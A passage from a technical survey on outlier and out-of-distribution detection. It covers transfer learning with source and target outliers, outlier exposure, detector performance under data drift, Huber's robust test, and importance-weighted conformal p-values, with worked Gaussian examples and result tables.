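A learner does not know ρ or Δ, so it cannot calculate which term is smaller. Kalan and Kpotufe let the target outliers decide. Their procedure trains one detector on the source outliers and another on the target outliers, both under the same false-alarm limit. It then counts how many target outliers each one misses. It keeps the source-trained detector if its miss rate exceeds that of the target-trained detector by no more than a tolerance of c√A, where

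A = (d/n_T) ln(n_T/d) + (1/n_T) ln(1/δ),

c is a constant and δ is an allowed chance of failure.

If the source-trained detector is better on the target, it passes this test with high probability. If it is worse, it either fails the test or passes because the difference is too small to detect with the sample. The chosen detector is therefore never much worse than the target-trained one. Its error matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, and choosing it doesn't require knowing ρ or Δ.

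The tolerance can be very large. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, it is 51 percentage points for 100 target outliers and 8.5 points for 10,000. A source-trained detector that missed 70% of 100 target outliers would not be rejected in favor of one that missed 20%. The procedure has a near-optimal rate, but an engineer with few target outliers could not rely on it to reject a bad source.

### When there are no target outliers

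The theorem allows n_T = 0, meaning no target outliers. Only the source term then remains, and if Δ is zero, enough source outliers will bring the excess error as close to zero as desired. But ρ and Δ describe how source and target are related, and nobody can check either without target outliers.

In the bell-curve example, suppose an engineer has unlimited normal scores from N(0,1) and unlimited source outliers from N(1,1). Δ is zero if the target outliers also follow N(1,1), but 0.40 if their standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 1. The engineer's data are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which case applies. A small Δ is therefore an assumption about unseen outliers, like the gap or the reference distribution that makes it possible to learn from normal data alone.

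A handful of target outliers can show that a source is bad, even when they are too few to train on. A source-trained detector that catches 26% of target outliers would have only a 0.25% chance of missing all 20 in a sample, so 20 misses would be strong evidence that the detector does not transfer. They would not determine Δ, however, because the outliers might be equally hard for every detector.

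### A working algorithm

Searching a class for the detector with the fewest errors is usually too slow, because a small change to the detector often leaves the error count unchanged and gives no direction for improvement. Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025), in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, replace the count with a smooth loss that a neural network can minimise. Their algorithm, TLNP, trains a series of networks to minimise

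target-outlier loss + λ_S × source-outlier loss + λ₀ × normal-data loss.

The method tries about a dozen values of λ_S from 0 to 100. For each one, it adjusts λ₀ until the false-alarm rate on the normal sample is close to α. It then keeps the networks whose miss rate on target outliers is within 0.5/√n_T of the lowest, and selects the one that misses the fewest source outliers. With 50 target outliers, a network can miss up to three more of them than the best network and still be kept. The final selection therefore uses source outliers only to choose among networks whose miss rates on target outliers are too close to distinguish clearly.

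The accompanying theorem has the same form as the earlier rate, but its constants are too large for the bound to be informative with samples of this size. With 50 target outliers and 85% confidence, the part of the bound that does not involve ρ or Δ is more than three times the largest value the loss can take, so the evidence that TLNP works with so few outliers is experimental.

The experiments used 50 target outliers, 2,500 source outliers and 4,000 normal examples. In three of them, the outliers were heavy rain (the top 5% or 10% of rainfall), with source and target in different places. In another, they were borrowers who fell seriously behind on their payments, with people over 36 as the source and younger people as the target. The last used simulated data in which source and target outliers had the same distribution. The false-alarm limit was 10% for the borrowers and 5% in the other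 experiments. The table shows Type II errors averaged over ten runs.

| Target | TLNP | Target outliers only | Source outliers only | Both pooled | Better of the two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, nearby source, first location | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Rain, nearby source, second location | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Rain, source on another continent | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
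| Younger borrowers | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Simulated data | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The last column shows a method based on Kalan and Kpotufe's procedure, which trains on each sample separately and uses target outliers to choose between the results. When the source was on another continent, the detector missed 72% of heavy rain with pooling, compared with 40% when it ignored the source. TLNP avoided this increase in misses. Its advantage over target-only training at the first location was small compared with the variation between runs.

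On the borrower data, training on either sample alone missed 83% of defaulters, hardly better than the 90% that random flagging would miss, while TLNP missed 57%. This improvement is consistent with the minimax rate, which ignores constant factors and describes the hardest distributions. In the simulation, the best possible detector would miss about 39%, and adding the 2,500 source outliers to the 50 target outliers removed most of the excess over that figure.

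TLNP measures its false-alarm rate on the same normal examples that trained the network. An engineer who needs a firm limit on that rate could reset the threshold with a separate calibration set, since P, the distribution of normal examples, does not change.

### Training on auxiliary outliers

Developers of image classifiers often have no outliers similar to those they expect. In 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which uses a large and varied collection of other images instead. The classifier learns to label normal images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for these other images. The detector then flags images whose highest class probability is low.

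Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what this score would be after ideal training. Let u be the probability that an input is normal rather than an auxiliary outlier, let m be the highest class probability if it is normal, and let K be the number of classes. The score is

um + (1 − u)/K.

The density ratio depends only on u, so the two can rank inputs differently. Suppose K = 10. An image that is 90% likely to be normal and, if normal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog scores 0.46. An image that is only 60% likely to be normal but, if normal, is certainly a cat scores 0.64. Outlier exposure flags the first image before the second, whereas the Neyman-Pearson detector for the auxiliary outliers flags the second image first.

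This difference had little practical effect in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to classify normal images and, using the same internal layers, to distinguish them from auxiliary outliers. The network detected new kinds of outlier about as well as outlier exposure did. They attribute much of the difference between methods to the choice of auxiliary outliers.

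*RODEO* (2025) shows how much the choice of outliers can matter. It compares Gaussian noise, ImageNet photographs and artificial outliers generated to lie near the normal data. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, on test images that no attacker had altered.

| Normal data | Noise | ImageNet photographs | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60.1 | 90.0 | 99.4 |
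| Manufactured goods (MVTec) | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| CT scans of the head | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |

ImageNet photographs work as well as generated outliers when the normal data are also photographs of everyday things, but for head scans they are hardly better than noise. For manufactured goods, generated outliers are no better than ImageNet photographs.

Text detectors depend on their auxiliary data in a similar way. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) built a detector for inputs to language models and gave it up to 10,000 passages of general web text as auxiliary outliers. For a model that summarises news, detection improved with more passages. They warn that the detector's boundary may be in the wrong place if the outliers it encounters in use differ from the auxiliary ones. Benchmarks can hide this problem. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) separates the part of a reported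 improvement in detection that survives a change of outlier dataset from the part that does not, and notes that the advantage of outlier exposure fades on larger benchmarks.

### Do classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question?

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six benchmarks with new kinds of object, though not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the auxiliary photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise shifted images of the original ten classes. These results come from one network design and one auxiliary dataset, and the accuracy figure measures wrong labels, not how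 many more false alarms the detector would raise.

A detector built on a classifier measures either how unsure the classifier is of the label or how far the input's features (the numbers in the network's last internal layer) are from those of the training data. Neither quantity shows whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and a detector based on its features had an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs. Images that contain several objects make a classifier unsure, although they come from the training distribution.

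Using known outliers did not reliably help detect unknown ones. Li and colleagues selected the features that best separated ImageNet from one set of outliers. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others. They also gave a classifier for keyboards and porcupines an extra "outlier" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

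Better features improve outlier detection only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers to estimate the best any feature-based detector could do. Even with a very large network, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult outlier set. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

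The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) trains separate measures of uncertainty for new kinds of object and for corrupted images. It reports the best detection among the methods it compares, without losing accuracy on corrupted images. A simpler solution is to train the detector as a separate network, which leaves the classifier unchanged. Accuracy on every shifted image may also be the wrong goal. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some changes make the original task impossible, in which case the system should reject the image.

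A good reply to the wider argument is that, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a detector does not have to measure the right quantity as long as it ranks inputs in the right order. Every score is optimal against some outliers, namely those whose density relative to normal inputs rises with the score. Classifier uncertainty is therefore a sound basis for detection if outliers become relatively more common as uncertainty increases. The same scores can also predict the classifier's own mistakes, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes, but in a Neyman-Pearson analysis, flagging an ambiguous normal image is still a false alarm.

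Only experiments can show whether real outliers have the required order, and flawed benchmarks can distort the results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's own training classes as an outlier. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper nevertheless describes its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. Recent results on harder outliers support Li and colleagues' concern. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained to classify ImageNet. Even with the best detector for each network, FPR95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%.

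## What happens to both errors when the normal data drift?

Unlike outlier shift, drift in the normal data from P to P′ can push the false-alarm rate above its limit, because the engineer set the threshold using data from P. As with the smoky surgical frames, the engineer has to decide which changed inputs the detector should accept before measuring the effect.

### Which changed inputs still count as normal?

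Suppose a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from clear photographs receives a photograph of a dog in fog. *COOkeD* (2025) counts this image as normal, because the classifier should be able to label it, and uses "outlier" only for new kinds of object. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats sketches and other restyled images of known objects as outliers, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same with artificially corrupted photographs.

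Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose a third rule, which is to flag whatever the classifier in use would get wrong.

| Rule | Foggy dog, labelled correctly | Foggy dog, labelled wrongly | Clear dog, labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all known kinds of object | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Flag all changed images | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| Flag the classifier's mistakes | Accept | Flag | Flag |

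The third rule is closest to what most users want, but it makes the Type I error harder to measure. Someone has to label the foggy images before counting the false alarms, and the count changes whenever the classifier does. Different detectors also do better under this rule. Averly and Chao found that the simplest score, the highest class probability, often beat newer ones at finding images the classifier got wrong, but no score was consistently best for both mistakes and new kinds of object. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, likewise found that simple probability scores were the best at detecting mistakes.

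The calculations below assume benign drift, in which the operator wants the system to accept the changed inputs, such as known objects in new weather.

### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced benchmarks in which a detector must accept known objects whose appearance has changed and still flag new kinds of object. In one benchmark, the classifier is trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. The normal test images are 10,000 other MNIST digits, 9,298 handwritten digits from the USPS collection and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. The outliers include images of letters and clothing in the same plain style as MNIST. The table shows, in per cent, how the highest class probability performed as a score.

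| Outliers | AUROC, MNIST only | AUROC, all digits | FPR95, MNIST only | FPR95, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 99.97 |
| Clothing | 99.4 | 39.7 | 2.5 | 99.90 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually ranks an outlier as more normal than a digit. To flag only 5% of the digits, the detector needs a threshold so high that it misses nearly every outlier. The drift here is extreme because colour photographs of house numbers, which look very different from MNIST images, make up more than half of the normal test images.

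Yang and colleagues concluded that the detectors relied on style. To test this, they built a score from the averages and spreads of the features in the network's first layer, which capture style but little content. On the original benchmark, without the extra digits, this score had an AUROC of at least 99.8% for both letters and clothing.

The paper's own score, SEM, is meant to remove style. It divides the density of the network's final features, which mix content and style, by the density of the style features, so the style part cancels if content and style are independent. With all the digits included, SEM missed 10.9% of letters and 68.6% of clothing at a 5% false-alarm rate. But with MNIST digits alone, it missed 40.1% of clothing, compared with 2.5% for the highest class probability. Ignoring style makes a detector more tolerant of drift but discards information that helps when the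 data haven't drifted.

Full-spectrum detection is still difficult in 2026. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for ImageNet with and without changed images of known objects, averaged over five outlier datasets. Its method, RAS, adjusts each image's features towards a typical profile before scoring them. KNN measures an image's distance to the nearest training images in feature space.

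| Score | AUROC, standard | AUROC, full-spectrum | FPR95, standard | FPR95, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 81.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 | 72.2 |
| ODIN | 83.6 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 71.3 |
| KNN | 82.6 | 66.3 | 48.8 | 67.1 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 70.3 | 40.9 | 61.6 |

The best full-spectrum method in the comparison, ASH, still missed 56.5% of outliers. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, describe a method that splits an image into parts, classifies each part, and checks whether the same combination of classes occurred in training. With each of two networks, it raised full-spectrum AUROC by about 3.5 percentage points over a strong recent method, compared with 2.1 and 0.7 points on the standard benchmark.

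Detection performance also depends on the kind of drift. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors based on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The detectors did best when the normal images came from the original ImageNet, then progressively worse with newly collected photographs, restyled images and corrupted images. Adapting the detectors with a few ImageNet examples made them more sensitive to changes in style.

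Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers can make the problem worse. *The Best of Both Worlds* proves a lower bound on a classifier's loss on changed images of known objects. The bound rises as the classifier becomes less certain about new kinds of object, and it is strongest when the two sorts of image are hard to tell apart. A detector that flags uncertain predictions would then also flag more of the changed images. However, Zhang and colleagues found in OpenOOD v1.5 that training on artificially altered images improved both standard and full-spectrum detection.

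### The Gaussian example after drift

In the Gaussian example, suppose the scores of normal inputs drift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), while outlier scores still follow N(2,1). The engineer can keep the old threshold or raise it by 0.5.

| Situation | Threshold | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 1.645 | 0.050 | 0.361 |
| After drift, old threshold | 1.645 | 0.126 | 0.361 |
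| After drift, new threshold | 2.145 | 0.050 | 0.558 |

If the threshold stays the same, false alarms become two and a half times as common, but the Type II error does not change because it depends only on the outliers. Raising the threshold to restore the false alarm limit reduces the share of outliers caught from 64% to 44%, because the normal and outlier distributions now overlap more. The density ratio between N(2,1) and N(0.5,1) still rises with the score, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no other rule based on this score can catch more outliers within that limit.

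Full-spectrum FPR95 measures the second of these effects, because the benchmark sets the threshold on a mixture that includes the changed images. It doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise if its operator kept the original threshold.

Drift in the other direction is less obvious because false alarms become rarer. If normal scores fall to N(−0.5,1), the old threshold gives a false-alarm rate of only 1.6%. The engineer could now lower the threshold to 1.145 and reduce the Type II error from 0.36 to 0.20.

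A dirty lens might raise every score by 0.5, including those of outliers. The old threshold then gives a Type I error of 0.126 and a Type II error of 0.20, and raising the threshold to 2.145 restores both original errors. Whether the detection rate after recalibration is lower than before the drift therefore depends on how the normal data move relative to the outliers.

Natural drift can be smaller than in the main example. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used standard detectors to distinguish ImageNet from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same kinds of object. Most had an AUROC between 54% and 59%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a 5% false-alarm rate would rise to between 6.6% and 9.3%. The paper concludes that the detectors are poorly suited to finding small shifts, but this insensitivity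 helps an operator who wants to accept the new photographs.

### Two bounds on the false-alarm rate

An engineer who doesn't know P′ exactly may still know roughly how far it is from P. If A is the region that the detector flags, then

P′(A) = P(A) + [P′(A) − P(A)] ≤ α + TV(P, P′),

by the definition of total variation distance.

In the Gaussian example, TV(P, P′) is 0.197, so the bound is 0.247, about twice the actual rate of 0.126. The bound is loose because much of the drift occurs among scores too low to trigger an alarm. P and P′ differ most in the probability that a score exceeds 0.25. The bound is exact when drift only moves inputs from the accepted region into the flagged one.

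For images, TV(P, P′) may be close to 1 even when the drift is harmless. The distributions of clear and smoky surgical frames, for example, have almost no overlap. The engineer can instead use the distance between the two distributions of scores, which is never larger because every set of scores corresponds to a set of images.

A second bound uses the density ratio p′/p, which is also the basis for reweighting calibration data. If p′(x) ≤ Bp(x) for every input x, adding up the density over the flagged region gives

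P′(A) ≤ B × P(A) ≤ Bα.

The ratio in the Gaussian example is exp(0.5s − 0.125), which grows without limit as the score s rises, so no finite B works. Recording every score above 3 as exactly 3 bounds the ratio without changing which inputs the detector flags. The largest ratio is then the probability of a score above 3 after drift divided by the probability before, which is 4.6. The bound is 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23.

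The density-ratio bound is more useful than the total variation bound when α is small because it shrinks with α. At α = 0.01, the threshold is 2.326 and the actual false-alarm rate after drift is 0.034. The density-ratio bound is 0.046, while the total variation bound is still 0.207.

The engineer can also use either bound to decide in advance how strict to be. With B = 4.6, limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.05/4.6, or about 1.1%, before drift ensures a rate of at most 5% afterwards. The threshold is then about 2.29, and the detector misses 62% of outliers, compared with 56% if the engineer knew P′ exactly. The total variation bound doesn't help here because the distance alone exceeds 0.05.

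### When inputs move only a short way

Total variation ignores how far inputs move. If a system records scores to one decimal place and drift adds 0.01 to each, the old and new distributions have no values in common, so their total variation distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, W is 0.01.

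*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) uses this distance to analyse a detector of text written by language models, with human writing as the normal data. The detector uses a language model's internal activations to convert each text into a point on a sphere, then scores the text by how far the point lies in the direction of machine-written text. When drift moves a point, its score changes by at most L times the distance it moves.

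For any margin m, a human text can trigger an alarm after drift only if at least one of these holds:

- Its old score was already above the threshold. The share of such texts is at most α plus a calibration error, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + 1/n for n calibration texts, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Its old score was within m below the threshold.
- Its score moved by more than m. By Markov's inequality, the share of such texts is at most LW/m.

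The Type I error is therefore at most the sum of the three shares, using whichever m makes the sum smallest. By the same reasoning, the Type II error is at most LW/m plus the share of outliers whose scores before drift were below the threshold plus m.

The drift bound includes a term for the share of normal inputs that score just below the threshold, so the guarantee weakens as that share grows. The bound does not assume the share is small. Liang and Li do make an assumption about scores near the threshold in a separate theorem, which concerns how well the detector learns when there is no drift.

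The bound supports robustness only to very small shifts, though Liang and Li conclude that their detector is robust to moderate ones. In the Gaussian example, with a known threshold and L = 1, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 12% when scores move by 0.01 on average. If every score rises by 0.01, the actual rate is only 5.1%. But if the drift moves only inputs just below the threshold to above it, the rate reaches 10%, so the bound is not far from the worst case.

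For a drift of 0.5, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 74%, but the actual rate is 12.6%. Most of the gap arises because the bound allows for a few inputs moving a long way. If the engineer knows that no score rises by more than 0.5, only inputs that scored above 1.145 before the drift can trigger an alarm. These make up 12.6% of inputs, exactly the false-alarm rate after drift.

### Huber's robust test

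These bounds show how much damage drift can do to a given detector. Peter Huber's 1965 paper *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* derives the detector with the best worst case. It assumes that most of the data keep their distribution and that a small share ε may follow any distribution H at all:

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εH.

The set of all such P′ is a contamination neighbourhood of P. Huber allows the outliers to be contaminated too, but the main idea is easier to see with Q fixed.

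The worst H puts all its inputs in the flagged region A, which makes the false-alarm rate (1 − ε)P(A) + ε. If ε is greater than α, this exceeds the limit for every nonempty region. If ε equals α, the limit holds only when P(A) = 0, and in the Gaussian example such a region catches no outliers either. So once a share α of the normal data may move anywhere, a deterministic detector can meet the limit only by flagging nothing or by flagging a region that has probability zero under P.

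Huber's solution is to find the P′ in the neighbourhood that is hardest to tell apart from Q. This distribution, P*, has density

- (1 − ε)p(x) where q(x)/p(x) is below a constant c, and
- (1 − ε)q(x)/c where q(x)/p(x) is at least c,

with c chosen so that the total probability is 1. The pair (P*, Q) is called least favourable. Its density ratio is min(q/p, c)/(1 − ε), which is the ordinary ratio clipped at c and rescaled.

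Any detector that meets the false-alarm limit for every P′ in the neighbourhood must meet it for P*, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma it cannot catch more outliers than the best test of P* against Q. That test thresholds the clipped ratio. P* puts all its contamination where the ratio is highest, so no other P′ in the neighbourhood gives the test a higher false-alarm rate. The test therefore meets the limit throughout the neighbourhood and catches at least as many outliers as any other detector that meets it.

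In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.02, c is about 12.3, and the ratio reaches c at a score of about 2.25. Higher scores count no more than 2.25 does. The table shows the best detectors for α = 0.05.

| Share ε that may move anywhere | Huber's detector | Detection rate | Best deterministic detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flags scores above 1.645 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.01 | Flags scores above 1.75 | 60% | 60% |
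| 0.02 | Flags scores above 1.87 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.04 | Flags 83% of scores above 2.03 | 40% | 38% |
| 0.05 | Flags 67% of scores above 1.95 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.10 | Flags 35% of scores above 1.69 | 22% | 0% |

For larger values of ε, flagging every score above the clipping point would exceed the false-alarm limit, so the detector flags a random share of them. At ε = 0.05, the worst drift puts 7.4% of normal inputs above the clipping point of 1.95, and flagging 67% of these gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Random flagging still detects some out-of-distribution inputs where a deterministic detector would detect none, but it may treat two identical inputs differently.

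Clipping matters more when a test combines several inputs by multiplying their density ratios. Without clipping, one normal input with a score of 10 would multiply the evidence for outliers by about 66 million. With clipping and ε = 0.02, the same input multiplies the evidence by at most about 12.6. If 2% of the outliers may also follow any distribution, Huber's test clips the ratio from below as well, so one very ordinary input cannot cancel the evidence from the rest.

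A contamination neighbourhood describes drift in which a few inputs change a great deal. It does not cover the drift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) for any ε below 1, because N(0.5,1) has too few very low scores. Someone who expects every input to change slightly needs a different neighbourhood, such as one based on Wasserstein distance.

### A batch test on new photographs

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how benign drift affects two tests for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Each test compares a batch of 50 new images with 100 clean images from CIFAR-10, then shuffles the two groups together many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The VD test compares how widely the images' features spread, and the PCD test compares how the features respond to random noise.

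The benign drift came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. PCD flagged 7.8% of these batches and VD flagged 9.8%, and both caught every batch of attacked images. Zhou and colleagues then raised the thresholds until each test flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. PCD still caught 99.6% of attacked batches and VD caught 99.9%. Restoring the false-alarm limit therefore lowered detection by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the Gaussian example.

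Much of this difference comes from testing 50 images at once, which makes both attacks and benign drift easier to detect. In the Gaussian example, a test on the average of 50 scores would flag 97% of drifted batches, compared with 12.6% of single drifted inputs. The low rates for CIFAR-10.1 show that the new photographs barely changed the two properties that VD and PCD measure. Neither test measures changes in the average features, which could still raise the false-alarm rate of a detector that checks one image at a time.

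Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the hypothesis that two distributions are identical with the hypothesis that they differ by no more than an acceptable amount. They leave the guarantees for such a test to future work. Their experiment also used CIFAR-10.1 batches to choose the new thresholds, so it shows what an engineer can achieve with a sample of drifted data already identified as clean.

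## Can the threshold be corrected for drift?

An engineer with a verified sample of drifted normal data can set a new threshold on it. Often, though, the only verified normal data are the old calibration set, drawn from P, and everything since is an unlabelled stream. Importance weighting reuses the old set by counting each example according to how much more common such inputs have become. The weight of an input x is

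w(x) = p′(x)/p(x).

Since w(x)p(x) = p′(x), integrating w(x)p(x) over any flagged region gives that region's probability under P′. A weighted count of false alarms on the old data therefore estimates the false-alarm rate after drift.

### The weighted p-value

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used these weights to keep prediction intervals valid after drift. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, extended the idea to p-values, including those for outlier detection. For a new input x with score s, and calibration inputs xᵢ with scores sᵢ,

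p = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over inputs with sᵢ ≥ s] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration inputs].

Without drift, every weight is 1 and this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If w is known, flagging inputs with p ≤ α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. The proof for scores without ties has four steps.

1. Pool the n calibration inputs with one new normal input, without recording which is new. Call them z₁, …, zₙ₊₁.
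2. If zₖ is the new one, it came from P′ and the others came from P. The density of this arrangement is p′(zₖ) times the product of the other p(zⱼ), which equals w(zₖ) times the product of all the p(zⱼ). That product is the same for every k.
3. Given the pool, the probability that zₖ is the new input is therefore w(zₖ) divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. The p-value of zₖ is the share of the total weight held by inputs that score at least as high. Only the highest-scoring inputs, with a combined share of at most α, have p ≤ α. By step 3, the new input is one of them with probability at most α.

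As before, the guarantee averages over calibration sets.

Sometimes w is known. Jin and Candès give the example of a reference panel of normal financial transactions whose compilers included extra female users to balance it. The sampling rates then determine the weights.

Testing many inputs at once needs more care, because weighted p-values can lose the positive dependence that justifies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Jin and Candès designed a replacement that keeps the false discovery rate at or below α times the share of normal inputs. In their outlier-detection simulations, the ordinary procedure found about as many outliers and also stayed within this limit, though there is no proof that it always will.

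### Two groups whose shares change

Suppose a calibration set contains 900 clear surgical frames and 100 smoky ones. Later, half of all frames are smoky, but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

| | Clear | Smoky | All frames after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in calibration | 90% | 10% | |
| Share after drift | 50% | 50% | |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 | |
| Flagged at the old threshold | 2% | 32% | 17% |
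| Flagged at a higher threshold | 1% | 8% | 4.5% |

The old threshold flagged 18 clear and 32 smoky calibration frames, or 5% of the set. A new smoky frame that scores exactly at this threshold has an unweighted p-value of 51/1,001, or 0.051. Its weighted p-value is (18 × 0.56 + 32 × 5 + 5)/1,005, or 0.17, close to the true false-alarm rate after drift. A smoky frame is flagged at α = 0.05 only if its score roughly reaches the higher threshold.

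Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few examples with large weights dominate the result. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 360 instead of 1,000. In an experiment on noise from aircraft wings, Tibshirani and colleagues found that weighting restored the average coverage of their intervals but made the coverage vary more between samples. Unweighted intervals varied about as much in coverage when the calibration set was reduced to the effective size.

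When the groups are visible, as they are here, the engineer could instead set a separate threshold for each. That would limit false alarms in both groups whatever their shares, but it would need enough calibration examples of each.

### Inputs that have become much more common

Weighting cannot help where P′ has probability and P has none. If the calibration set came from operations without smoke, reweighting its clear frames would not show how smoky frames score. Giving every smoky frame an infinite weight would make its p-value 1, so the false-alarm limit would hold but the detector would miss every smoky outlier.

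Large finite weights cause a milder version of the same problem. The new input's weight appears in the numerator, so its p-value is at least w(x)/(w(x) + Σw(xᵢ)), however high its score. The calibration weights average about 1, so an input of weight w needs roughly 19w calibration examples before the detector can flag it at α = 0.05. With 36 clear and 4 smoky calibration frames, for example, no smoky frame could have a p-value below 5/45, or about 0.11.

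The next table applies this to the Gaussian example, where normal scores drift from N(0,1) to N(m,1). The threshold is the one that would give a 5% false-alarm rate after drift.

| Drift m | Threshold | Weight at the threshold | Calibration examples needed to flag it | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 1 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.145 | 2.6 | 49 | 779 |
| 1 | 2.645 | 8.5 | 162 | 368 |
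| 2 | 3.645 | 198 | 3,770 | 18 |

Weighting can make a more extreme input look less suspicious. With m = 1 and 1,000 calibration examples, an input that scores 3 has a p-value of about 0.035, and the detector flags it. An input that scores 5 has a weight of 90 and a p-value of about 0.08, so the detector accepts it. Recording every score above 3 as exactly 3, as before, solves this problem because all such inputs then have a weight of 17 and a p-value of about 0.04.

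Jin and Candès's version of the p-value multiplies the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This preserves the guarantee and removes the floor, but makes detection partly random. A smoky frame that scores higher than all 40 calibration frames would be flagged 45% of the time.

### Estimated weights

Engineers usually estimate w by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs and converting its output to a ratio, as described earlier for q/p. The two samples can be different sizes, because that only multiplies the weights by a constant, which cancels in the p-value.

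Estimated weights worked well in the experiment on wing noise. The intervals were meant to miss 10% of measurements, and they missed 9.8% without drift and 17.8% after it. Weighting reduced the miss rate after drift to 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with estimated ones. But this was an easy case, because there were only five input variables and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, could represent the drift exactly. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

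Angelopoulos and colleagues point to several results on what remains of the guarantee when the weights are only approximately right. The earlier total variation bound shows where the error comes from. Suppose the engineer estimates the weights from separate data. They are then exactly right for some other distribution P̂, with density proportional to the estimated weight times p. The p-value is valid for inputs from P̂, so for inputs from P′ the false-alarm rate is at most

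α + TV(P̂, P′).

If the engineer believes that 40% of frames are smoky when the true share is 50%, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 15%. The actual false-alarm rate may be much closer to 5%. For example, a threshold that flags 1.3% of clear frames and 10.5% of smoky ones has a false-alarm rate of 5.0% at the estimated shares and 5.9% at the true ones.

Weights based on a few features correct only for changes in those features. In the surgical example, a new camera that raised the scores of smoky frames would make the weights wrong even if the engineer knew the share of smoke exactly. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study prediction sets for classifiers when a change in sensors or appearance alters how each class looks. They note that weighting by the inputs is not generally enough there, because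 the relation between inputs and labels may change.

### When the stream already contains outliers

An outlier detector faces a further difficulty. The classifier needs a sample from P′, but the available stream also contains the outliers that the detector is supposed to find. If they make up a share π of the stream, the classifier estimates

(1 − π)w(x) + πq(x)/p(x).

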